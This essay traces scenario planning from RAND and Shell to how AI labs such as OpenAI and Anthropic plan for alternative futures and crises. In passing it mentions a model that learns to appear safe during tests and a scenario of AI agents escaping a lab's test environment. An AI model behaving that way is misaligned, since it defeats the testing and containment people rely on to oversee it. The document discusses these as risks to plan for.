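# Corporate scenario planning and its use in AI lab strategy

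## What scenario planning is and how it spread from RAND and Shell

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an unpredictable future. Planners write several different accounts of how events could go, then ask how a current decision would turn out in each. The method came out of American nuclear strategy in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and consultants sold it to companies and governments around the world. It has now reached the AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments and think tanks also apply it to advanced AI, through written scenarios and exercises in which officials talk through an invented crisis.

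### The basic terms

A baker whose lease runs out in two years has to decide whether to renew it and whether to pay for a second oven. The results of her decisions will depend partly on things she does not control, such as the price of flour, the number of commuters who pass the shop, and her competitors' plans. Planners call these outside factors driving forces.

Some of the driving forces are already settled. A builder has nearly finished two hundred houses at the end of the baker's street, and the buyers have signed, so she knows the street will have more residents. The houses are a predetermined element, a development already under way that belongs in every scenario she writes. A supermarket chain has also applied to build on the estate. The council's decision is a critical uncertainty because its outcome is unknown and matters more to her trade than anything else on the list.

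A consultant might tell her there is a 70 per cent chance that the supermarket opens by the end of next year. That is a forecast, a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that can be scored afterwards. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to inform a decision. In one scenario, the supermarket opens in the spring and her trade in plain loaves collapses. The new residents want coffee and somewhere to sit, so the second oven stands idle and she wishes she had bought tables. In another, the council refuses the supermarket and she cannot bake enough to meet demand. These two form a scenario set, which is two or more scenarios built to differ on what matters to the decision. Both include the two hundred houses. Neither has a probability attached, and the baker has not failed if events follow neither exactly. She is looking for a choice she could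 live with in both, perhaps a short lease with an option to extend.

Practitioners insist on distinguishing scenarios from forecasts. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) warns against mistaking a pair of assumed oil prices, such as $20 and $40, for scenarios. Those are two forecasts, whereas a scenario has to explain the events that lead to the price. In a film Shell made about its own practice, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says it is tempting to think the exercise is about the future, when it is really about how people make decisions now. The distinction is harder to maintain than this suggests, because scenario planning owes its fame to the belief that Shell predicted the 1973 oil shock, which credits it with a successful forecast.

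### Herman Kahn, from nuclear war to corporate seminars

Herman Kahn was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, the Californian think tank that advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, RAND usually compared thousands of possible weapon systems by computer and picked the best. Kahn came to think that this left out the hardest part. In a 1957 RAND survey, he and Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical uncertainty", the random variation that a computer can handle, from "real uncertainty", which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things (Fosbrook, 2017, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*). For example, calculation can't settle how a strategist should weigh a civilian's life against a soldier's, or a neutral's against an ally's.

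Kahn's answer was to tell stories that showed, step by step, how a hypothetical situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The name "scenario" came from the film business. In *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, Art Kleiner credits it to Leo Rosten, a screenwriter Kahn knew in Los Angeles.

In 1960 Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, which argued that a country could fight and survive a nuclear war. The next year he left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute with Max Singer and Donald Brennan. There he applied his scenario method to economic and social questions, and by the end of the 1960s large companies were paying to hear him. These companies had made forecasts by projecting past growth forward, and after the upheavals of 1968 fewer executives trusted the results. In December 1969 Hudson began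 a study of the future of the corporation, aimed at these executives.

In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice at about the same time as Kahn. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) says that the Americans came to attach probabilities to their futures, while the French asked which future people ought to want. The two men who brought scenarios into Shell knew both schools but adopted neither practice, and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

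### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced a computer system, the Unified Planning Machinery, that planned everything from the oil well to the petrol station six years ahead, assuming that existing trends would continue. The same year Jimmy Davidson, who headed planning for exploration and production, assigned a company veteran named Ted Newland to think about the future, with few other instructions. Newland wrote a study of the year 2000 that questioned whether oil consumption could keep growing as it had and suggested that producing countries might take control of their own oil.

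Pierre Wack, head of planning at Shell's French company, developed similar doubts. In 1967 Newland and Wack took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson 2020), a history based on Wack's papers at Oxford, reports that the exercise produced two scenarios, one of free trade and steady growth, and one of protectionism and state control in which the oil companies declined as the great coal companies had.

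Wack's own first attempt at scenarios, in France, was simpler. He crossed two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the French state would loosen its grip on the oil market, and got four futures. This is the layout now called a two-by-two matrix: four scenarios made by crossing two critical uncertainties, each with two outcomes. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles he published in the *Harvard Business Review* after retiring, judged the result almost useless to anyone who had to decide something. Combining obvious uncertainties yielded obvious strategies that contradicted each other. (The second article, *Shooting the Rapids*, dealt with scenarios for the shorter term.)

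Wack joined the planning group in London in 1971, where the team's first set had four scenarios. One continued the existing plans. In another, the producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel when their Tehran price agreement with the oil companies came up for renewal in 1975. In a third, the economy grew at half the rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Senior managers found the set reasonable but, as before, nothing came of it. Wack thought this was because the scenarios gave them uncertainties but no basis for judging them. He did not think the managers were timid, since they routinely bet millions on whether a hole in the sea bed would contain oil, but for those bets they had geology to reason with.

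The planners then asked what each oil-producing country would want, since those countries' decisions would settle the unknowns. They calculated that Iran would add to its reserves for about five years and then start to run them down, at which point it would want higher prices rather than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than dollars in a bank. When the team sorted the main exporters by the size of their reserves and their capacity to spend the revenue, it found none with plenty of both, so the governments that could pump much more oil had no reason to. Meanwhile, demand kept rising, by about 20 per cent a year in Japan, and American oil production had peaked.

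Wack illustrated this kind of reasoning with a monsoon on the upper Ganges. Once heavy rain has fallen in the mountains, anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. Wack considered the end of cheap, ever-expanding oil supplies a similarly predetermined element. The uncertainties were when it would come, how far the price would rise, and how governments and companies would react.

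In September 1972, Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. The A family assumed that supply would tighten around the 1975 renegotiation, and that either companies would cope through the market, governments would take over, or nobody would solve the problem and an energy crisis would follow. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, to show managers what they had to believe to carry on as before. One B scenario, which the planners nicknamed the "three miracles", required every promising oil region to succeed at once, producing countries to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident to interrupt supply when there was no spare capacity left. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent in each region. If there were, say, five independent regions, the chance of succeeding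 in all of them would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in four hundred.

This got the directors' attention. They extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, told those companies to test their existing strategies against two of the A scenarios, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. The planners believed they had convinced the company, but over the following months they found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

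Wack concluded from this that scenarios had to change how managers saw the world. Those that didn't, he wrote, were like water on a stone. For 1973, the team dropped the comfortable futures and started from the disruption, which they illustrated with an image of a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. For managers who still hoped for a reprieve, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that those managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. Five years was roughly the time needed to build a new oil facility, and fifteen the time needed to pay it off.

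Shell's planners told the exploration and production side that it was about to lose most of its concessions, and with them its traditional source of profit. They told refiners, shippers and marketers that oil, whose sales had always outgrown the economy, would become a low-growth business. Because the shock would hit each country differently, one strategy for the whole group would no longer work. The planners also considered how the crisis would play out before, during and after a downturn, and concluded that Shell should prepare for a worse slump than it otherwise would have.

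In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab producers cut supplies to countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. Wack credits the scenarios with giving Shell's scattered companies a shared understanding of what had happened. He says this helped the group decentralise further and adjust faster. Kleiner adds that the company had already begun to bring back routine cost-saving measures it had neglected during the boom. Shell had also been buying into other industries, including coal, metals and nuclear power.

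### How much the scenarios helped

In its anniversary book, Shell (2013) says its decision makers were mentally prepared for the oil crisis because they had already imagined it, while the rest of the world was caught off guard. Parts of this account hold up well. The planners did identify why power would shift to the producing countries, and they presented those reasons to the directors a year before the embargo. The account holds up less well on the price of oil.

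Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and worked in the scenario team, quotes the company's planning documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He reports that in January 1971 the planners could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In the January 1973 planning book, the highest price in any scenario was $6.15, in "Energy Crisis". Kleiner's profile in strategy+business says the planners warned of prices as high as $10 and that the actual price was $13 by 1975. The $6.15 figure is safer because Jefferson quotes the documents and Kleiner gives no source.

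A higher price estimate did circulate at the top of Shell, though apparently not through the scenarios. Jefferson says that before joining the company he had privately given its chairman, Sir David Barran, a best guess of $10 to $12. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a study of British government archives and Wack's papers, cites a British government report of May 1973 with a crisis price of $9, close to what Barran had mentioned to ministers in 1971. Jefferson is not a neutral judge of his own guess, but if he is right, the best price estimate at Shell came from a private conversation rather than from the scenarios.

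The timing was off as well. The planners expected trouble around 1975, which was near enough to be useful. But in October 1971, Barran and Victor Rothschild, Shell's former head of research, told the prime minister, Edward Heath, that a crisis was ten to twenty-five years away. BP, a rival that did not have Wack's scenarios, gave the government a similar warning, which weakens the case for the method more than the dating error does. Kleiner himself says that everyone in the oil industry knew that change in the Arab world threatened the old order, and that Shell differed in being willing to act on it.

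The evidence is mixed on whether Shell acted on its scenarios. By Wack's own figure of one third, most of the company did not, at least in the months after the 1972 presentation. He adds that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts, but the embargo would have done that without a scenario team. Turnbull, however, finds in Wack's papers that the work led the directors to lobby governments, and that Newland's early study had encouraged them to diversify. Jefferson confirms the link to diversification, but one of the best-documented effects of the scenarios on Shell's investments was an expensive mistake. The 1971 scenarios pointed towards coal and nuclear energy, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which had a gas-cooled reactor design. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit, and its partner bought it out.

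The governments that Shell warned did little better. Rothschild had gone on to run Heath's in-house think tank, where his staff wrote their own scenarios, titled "Easy", "Scarce" and "Crisis". The Department of Trade and Industry kept predicting that oil would get cheaper. Davidson came to Whitehall in December 1973, during the oil embargo, to explain Shell's thinking, but the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

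Fosbrook traces much of the heroic version of this story to a publishing business that, from the late 1980s, promoted visionary thinkers to executives. Kleiner wrote the main account of Wack as a corporate heretic. He then ghostwrote the two best-known books by former Shell planners, Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* and Arie de Geus's *The Living Company*, so the sources that repeat the story often share a writer.

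Angela Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Roland Kupers was a senior executive there. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran and, despite having every reason to be kind, concluded that there are no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They call the oil-crisis story "mythology". They think that scenarios written for a particular project or country improved decisions directly, and that the global ones helped indirectly by making managers readier to question the official view. This modest claim is more believable than the legend, although it rests mostly on the testimony of people who did the work. Shell came close to ending the practice at least three times, and top management largely ignored it in the 1980s. Cornelius and colleagues concede that the later scenarios underestimated China's rise and the new scale of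 terrorism.

Andersson has a more basic disagreement, about what the scenarios were for. She argues that Shell used them to answer the producing countries and the environmentalists who said that oil was running out, and to persuade managers and Western governments that the world still needed large oil companies. If she is right, the visits to ministers were closer to lobbying than to public service. Turnbull's archival evidence gives this some support, since Shell wanted consumers to save energy partly to head off heavier state control. Shell's analysis of the producing countries was still good on the whole. But people who write scenarios usually have a stake in which one their audience prepares for, a problem that also arises with Shell's climate scenarios.

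### Peter Schwartz and Global Business Network

Wack and Newland left Shell in the early 1980s, and Peter Schwartz soon took over the scenario team. Schwartz came from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, which had its own tradition of scenario work. The engineer Willis Harman had been running studies of alternative futures there since the late 1960s. His group combined mathematical planning with an interest in mysticism and changing values, and drew branching trees of possible histories.

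In 1987 Schwartz, Napier Collyns of Shell and several others founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught scenario planning to large companies (Andersson dates it to 1988 and counts Wack among the founders). Its standard tool was the two-by-two matrix. Wilkinson and Kupers note that the matrix was never central to Shell's own work, and that people associate it with Shell only because Schwartz promoted it afterwards. The form that spread furthest was the one Wack had tried in France and found inadequate. The obvious reason it sold is that a group can fill in a matrix in a few days, whereas the study of the producing countries had taken a skilled team many months. At Shell's thirtieth-anniversary celebration in 2002, Collyns complained that years of research had shrunk into workshops of three or four days, after which people went back to business as usual.

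Kleiner describes helping an internet service provider write four scenarios at the height of the dot-com bubble. Three were optimistic. In the fourth, which the group called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. The clients would not take Gruel seriously or build up the cash they would need if it happened. It came true, and the company failed.

The consultancy Monitor bought Global Business Network in 2000, and Deloitte acquired Monitor in 2013 after Monitor went bankrupt. Schwartz had by then moved to the software company Salesforce, where he leads strategic planning and has held the title of chief future officer. Scenario planning was common by that time. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, which Wilkinson and Kupers cite, 65 per cent of companies expected to use it in 2011.

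### From RAND's war games to "The Day After"

While Kahn was writing stories about crises, others at RAND were acting them out. In the mid-1950s the social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran political games in which players took the parts of governments and a separate side, called Nature, introduced events that no government controlled. These were early strategy games, in which rival teams make moves that change what happens next. The Pentagon adopted the format, and in the 1960s senior American officials played out the Vietnam War in a series of games called Sigma.

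In the early 1990s Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear policy at the National Security Council, and colleagues at RAND designed a shorter kind of exercise, called "The Day After", about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Players act as advisers who must agree on recommendations for a president or a cabinet. They begin in a crisis some years in the future. The organisers then move the clock past a catastrophe, which in the early versions was the use of a nuclear weapon, and ask what to do next. Finally, they bring the players back to the present and ask which policies, if adopted now, would have prevented the crisis or left the country better prepared for it. In 1995 RAND ran a version for the Defense Department on attacks through computer networks.

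The Day After method is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an invented crisis. The organisers write the catastrophe beforehand, and it happens whatever the players advise. Wack's team at Shell started with forces already at work and followed them forward to several futures, whereas a Day After group starts from one bad future and works back to today's policy. A group can do this in a day, but it learns nothing about futures the organisers did not write.

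### Which lines reach the AI labs

RAND is the clearest link between this history and work on advanced AI. It now holds Day After exercises about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and these keep the name and design of its 1990s exercises. RAND's main audience is government, though, not the labs. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was also one of the first members of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. His membership is no evidence that Anthropic took a planning method from RAND.

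Shell's influence on the AI labs is harder to trace than RAND's. Fosbrook and Andersson end their histories with the Global Business Network of the 1990s, before any of today's AI labs existed. Schwartz's employer, Salesforce, has invested in Anthropic, but that is not evidence about Anthropic's use of scenarios. OpenAI's four-scenario matrix has the form that Global Business Network taught, but the resemblance alone cannot establish that OpenAI learned it from there. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report from about 2003, which found that some 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed followed Shell's process or derived from it. A lab that took its method from almost any handbook would therefore produce something resembling Shell's work, even if nobody involved had met a Shell planner.

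## Deciding the purpose: what AI labs use scenarios for

Wack's team at Shell wrote scenarios for directors who had to decide what to build, while officials play RAND's Day After exercises to practise for a crisis. Neither group would get much out of the other's material, so planners have to settle the purpose before they write anything. AI labs use scenarios for four purposes: to inform their own choices, to rehearse a crisis, to think about the long-run effects of AI on society, and to persuade people outside the company.

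### The design each purpose needs

Suppose a lab fears that a criminal will use its newest model to break into a country's banks and shut them down.

If the lab's executives are deciding whether to release the model next month, the attack should be only one of several scenarios. In another, they release the model and little happens. In a third, they hold it back and a rival releases an equally dangerous one three weeks later. The scenarios have to differ on the things that would make the executives regret their choice, and someone has to be able to state that choice. Afterwards, it is fair to ask whether the scenarios changed their decision.

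A scenario for a rehearsal only has to describe the attack, and as with a fire drill, it hardly matters how likely the event is. The details matter more, such as who takes the first call from the bank, who may switch the model off at three in the morning, and what the company tells a regulator while it still doesn't know whether its model played a part. The people taking part should be the ones who would do these jobs in a real attack. A rehearsal has gone well if it uncovers an embarrassing problem, for instance that the only engineer who can cut off the attacker's access is on a plane.

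In work on long-run effects, the attack is only one episode. Researchers might ask who, if anyone, will control the banks once software makes most of the lending decisions. Executives don't need the answer urgently. The work requires historians, lawyers and economists who are free to reach conclusions the company dislikes. It is also the hardest kind to check, since nobody will know for decades whether the answer was any good.

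A writer who uses a scenario to persuade needs an audience and one future that the audience will remember. The writer usually knows the conclusion before starting and picks a future that leads to it. This isn't dishonest if the writer is open about it, and planners inside companies do it too. Shell used its "three miracles" scenario to talk managers out of complacency. But Shell's managers could compare that scenario with the others in the set, while a senator who reads a single story about collapsing banks can't see the futures the writer left out.

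### Mistaking one purpose for another

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a storyline scenario, a single detailed and dated narrative of the future. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation". It has two endings, a race and a slowdown, and a reader looking for advice could easily mistake the slowdown for a recommended plan. Readers also remember the year in a dated story as its claim. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

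Four of the five writers then used the same form for a different purpose. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. They call this their "positive vision", so citing it as their prediction misreads it.

Worst cases are just as easy to misread. *We've been warned* (Axios, 2026) discusses a scenario by Citrini Research, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which neither governments nor markets respond effectively to an economic slump. The article lists it among several pieces that drove debate and in some cases moved markets, and adds that they were probably wrong. A company can reasonably use a worst case like this to find out how much it could survive. But an investor who sells shares because of it is treating it as a forecast, even though it leaves out the responses that would normally limit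 the damage.

### OpenAI: a chief futurist, a think tank and drills

In February 2026 OpenAI made Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had worked there for more than eight years, its chief futurist. Achiam introduced himself in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, an issue of OpenAI's newsletter for policy people in Washington. He would study how the world changes in response to AI, with help from Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. One theme was unplanned side effects. Achiam wrote that the web brought online shopping, but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns and gave private firms satellite images that only armed forces used to have. The other theme was how markets and rivalry between countries change when anyone can get a better answer by paying for a model to run longer.

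This is long-run thinking, but in the same issue it was also used to persuade. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, presented a paper on AI and international security by Achiam, Pruet and others at the company. She said that plausible futures for AI are unusually far apart, from gradual adoption to sudden jumps in capability. She argued, and Wack would have agreed, that the countries that do best may be those that understand this range rather than those that guess most precisely. She also warned that governments that wait for certainty may fall behind, and that the gap between what AI can do and what institutions use it for could be destabilising. The natural conclusion is that governments should adopt AI sooner, which would benefit OpenAI because it sells AI. A government's own set of scenarios would need at least one future in which early adoption was a mistake, perhaps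 because a ministry had come to depend on a system that failed under pressure, but Baker doesn't offer one.

Achiam held the post for less than six months. In July 2026 he announced that he would leave on the 24th (秦, 2026, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, in Chinese). He gave no specific reason, but said that people could now work towards the same mission outside a leading lab. OpenAI had not named a successor.

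The job probably gave Achiam little say in the company's decisions. Until February he had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which existed to promote the company's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company broke up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere as Achiam changed jobs. The Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, says that Achiam also lost the power to review new products before launch, but gives no source. If that is true, he was less involved in product decisions as OpenAI's futurist than he had been before.

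By the time Achiam left, OpenAI had a second futures team, Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined as its head on 6 July. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the small team would report to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and cover catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market, and how the labs should relate to governments and society. It would also work on proposals for legislation and on how OpenAI governs itself. Ball said he chose to work inside a lab partly because he thinks the labs will shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important rules for AI. Kwon said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that the company would benefit from having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking".

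On paper, Strategic Futures has a route into the lab's own choices, but its published work has so far gone to outsiders. OpenAI's job advert, *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, describes the team as "like an internal think tank" that concentrates on research and writing. It lists the post under Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments. This may only be how the careers page sorts vacancies, but the difference matters because a team that answers to the head of strategy is better placed to question a product launch than one in the policy department. According to the advert, the team also forms views of desirable long-range outcomes and works out which choices make them more likely. That is closer to the work of Berger and de Jouvenel, who asked which future people ought to want, than to anything Shell did.

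The team's blog opened in August. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) asks how a free society should change so that people keep their rights once AI becomes powerful enough to transform it. Ball argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and workers to pay taxes, so they have had to keep many people on their side. He worries that if machines can do the policing and data centres can produce the revenue, rulers may no longer need anyone's consent. Elections could continue while voters lost their influence. He wants power to check power, but he doesn't conclude that it should be spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any individual can easily harm millions would also be out of balance.

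Ball says this work will take a lot of forecasting, for example of how companies will be organised, and he compares the change to the way the railways gave rise to the modern corporation. He assumes that transformative AI will arrive, which makes its arrival a predetermined element in Shell's terms. This is reasonable for a question about the distant future of democracy, but it would be a poor starting point for a lab deciding how fast to build, since the speed is one of the things the lab controls. Ball has kept to the long view since. In November, in *The Silent Consensus*, the text of a Harvard lecture, Ball (2026) set aside the wave of software flaws that AI systems had just uncovered to talk about where things might be heading.

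Both essays begin with a note that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily OpenAI's. They are therefore not statements of company policy, and OpenAI did not commit itself to anything by publishing them.

OpenAI's use of rehearsal predates both futures teams. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early set of rules for handling dangerous models, made the Preparedness team responsible for safety drills and required a new advisory group to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. In June 2024, OpenAI took part in the first joint exercise with federal officials on a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack, which is the kind of difference rehearsals are good at revealing.

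### Anthropic's three futures

The clearest public case of a lab tying different futures to its own work is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It focuses on one uncertainty, how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and divides the range from very easy to impossible into three scenarios.

In the optimistic future, labs' existing safety methods are largely enough. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. In the second, a model corrects its own answers against written principles. The main remaining dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic's safety research would then matter less, and the company might shift to helping policymakers with those problems.

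In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it, and Anthropic's job is to identify the risks and spread safe training methods. If the problem is at the easier end, improving Constitutional AI may be enough. If it is harder, Anthropic's most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, which means examining a neural network's internals to work out what it is computing.

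In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods fail, and would raise the alarm. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, it might call for a halt to AI progress while researchers everywhere worked on safety.

None of Anthropic's three futures contains any events or actors, so they are less detailed than anything Shell would have called a scenario. Shell's planners also had to guess what the Saudi government would choose to do, whereas the difficulty of making AI safe doesn't depend on anyone's choices, and research can reveal it. This explains why Anthropic spreads its research across a "portfolio" and doesn't bet on one future. It wants better methods for making AI safe and better ways of measuring whether AI is safe. In the pessimistic future, the methods fail, and Anthropic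 can use the measurements to prove that to others. The company attaches no probabilities to the three futures, but it aims mostly at the intermediate one, where it thinks research can change the outcome most.

Safety test results can be hard to interpret. Researchers would see a model pass every test in a very optimistic future, but also in one of the worst, where the model has learned to appear safe during tests. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and hopes that interpretability can tell the two cases apart. It says that until there is enough evidence otherwise, it should act as though the pessimistic case may be true.

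The three futures work well as a guide to how Anthropic divides its safety research, but they help much less with the bigger decision of whether to build the most capable models at all. Anthropic justifies building them separately, arguing that safety researchers need such models to study. In the pessimistic future, building them would be dangerous. The company admits that a safety-minded lab could speed up a dangerous technology, and in 2023 it promised to set limits on how capable its models could become without matching safety standards. But it named no test result that would convince it that it was in the pessimistic future. It also wrote the post partly to win public and private support for safety research, so the three futures also served to persuade readers.

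Since then Anthropic has set up the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Its recruits at launch included the economist Anton Korinek, who is to study how AI could change economic activity, and Matt Botvinick, who leads work on AI and the rule of law. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the questions the institute wants to answer. One is how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, and what kind of tabletop exercise would really test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments. Anthropic doesn't claim to have held such a drill. Another question is whether companies and states need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

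Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who heads the institute, told Axios (*Intelligence explosion*, 2026) that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Anyone can check this forecast in January 2029, but the fire drill would be just as useful if the forecast turned out wrong. Axios also called the institute "a positioning play" that extends Anthropic's brand as the responsible lab. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the questions worse.

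### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other large developers show no public sign of an equivalent. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from technology, compared the published safety strategies of eight AI companies and credited only Anthropic with long-term scenarios. For Google DeepMind it listed a safety framework and a research plan that covers misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For Meta it listed a safety framework and essays by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg about open-source AI and superintelligence.

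Safety frameworks of this kind require a company to add safeguards or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. They don't describe what the world might look like by then, or what a rival or a government would be doing. The comparison is limited as evidence on planning because it relies on published documents and on what companies chose to tell the institute in a survey, predates both of OpenAI's futures posts, and leaves out Microsoft. Microsoft took part in the 2024 attack simulation, so it does rehearse with others, but this doesn't show how it plans.

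### The private exercises of October 2026

The most detailed account of what executives do in private is a news story, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). It reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks or the internet, or even from power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a lab's test environment, or with someone using a released model in a way nobody foresaw. As an example of what one person can do, Curi cites a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it.

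The planning she describes is about the politics that follow. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by midterm elections then less than four weeks away, will move fast to shut AI down but find it hard. Congress is ageing and may lack the expertise. The economy has come to depend on building AI infrastructure, so slowing construction could do damage. Anyone can already download capable, openly released models, and no law can recall them. Even if Democrats held both chambers, the companies would expect the party to be divided.

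The proposals they might face include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development and a mandatory kill switch. The kill switch has supporters in both parties and some in the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Executives know that no regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first disaster. Curi writes that the planning therefore focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress".

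Most of this is persuasion, although it is set up as a rehearsal. Someone rehearsing the attack would ask who turns the model off and who warns the banks, and RAND's Day After players would finish by asking how to prevent it. Curi reports neither kind of question, though her sources may have talked only about politics, and the labs may do that work elsewhere. The assumptions also suit AI companies. Each obstacle is a reason why shutting AI down would fail, and the companies would like Congress to believe all of them. They may be true, but a planner who wanted to test them would add a future in which Congress acted quickly and it worked. There is some precedent for Congress acting quickly. A Democratic aide reminded Curi that the parties cooperated in the 2008 financial crisis and during COVID.

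Curi writes that many leading researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, and many insiders told her to expect one within six to twelve months. Anthropic declined to comment, but OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help the company to prepare. Both accounts can be true, since a company can drill for likely and unlikely events alike. It is also unclear whether the spokesperson and Curi's sources were describing the same meetings. The emergency exercises sound like the safety drills in OpenAI's early framework, while the executives' planning for a hostile Congress sounds like the work of a policy department.

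### How little is public

Company documents show that the futures teams exist, that Anthropic divided its research according to three futures, and that OpenAI assigned a team to run safety drills. A few more details come from named people, including Ball's reporting line and Clark's forecast. The claim that executives hold exercises comes only from Curi's unnamed sources, as do the details about the event they imagine, their political assumptions and their interest in Congress. OpenAI has confirmed only that it holds exercises of some kind, and Anthropic has not confirmed any of these claims.

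No lab has publicly shown that a scenario changed one of its decisions. Anthropic comes closest, saying that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Its examples are the release of economic data it would otherwise have kept private, and threat analyses that feed into Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Both examples come from measuring what AI does now, which did not require a scenario.

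This doesn't prove that the labs' scenarios have no effect. Shell kept its scenarios to itself for years, and Wack published his account only in 1985, long after the oil shock. But that account described the presentation, the orders the directors gave and the two thirds of decision centres that carried on as before. RAND has already disclosed more than the labs have, through its exercises on advanced AI. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, is an after-action report, the organisers' written account of what players decided and what was learned, which outsiders can read and dispute. No AI lab appears to have published one for an exercise of its own.

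## Building a set of alternative futures

OpenAI has published one scenario set of the kind that consultants taught to companies in the 1990s. Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* came out around the turn of 2026 as an issue of *The Prompt*, a newsletter from OpenAI's global affairs staff. Sam Brannen belongs to the Intelligence & Investigations team, which tracks malicious uses of AI. In about a page, he describes four futures for the contest between American and Chinese AI over the next two years. He explains enough of his reasoning for a reader to check it against the standard procedure. A clear public version of that procedure is *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), which the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced with consultants for officials new to this work.

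### The decision and the time span

Planners start by agreeing on a scoping question, which sets what decisions the scenarios should inform, how far ahead to look and what the subject includes. If the question is too narrow, planners may miss relevant changes. In GO-Science's example, planners working on the future of the car may never notice that people are finding other ways to travel.

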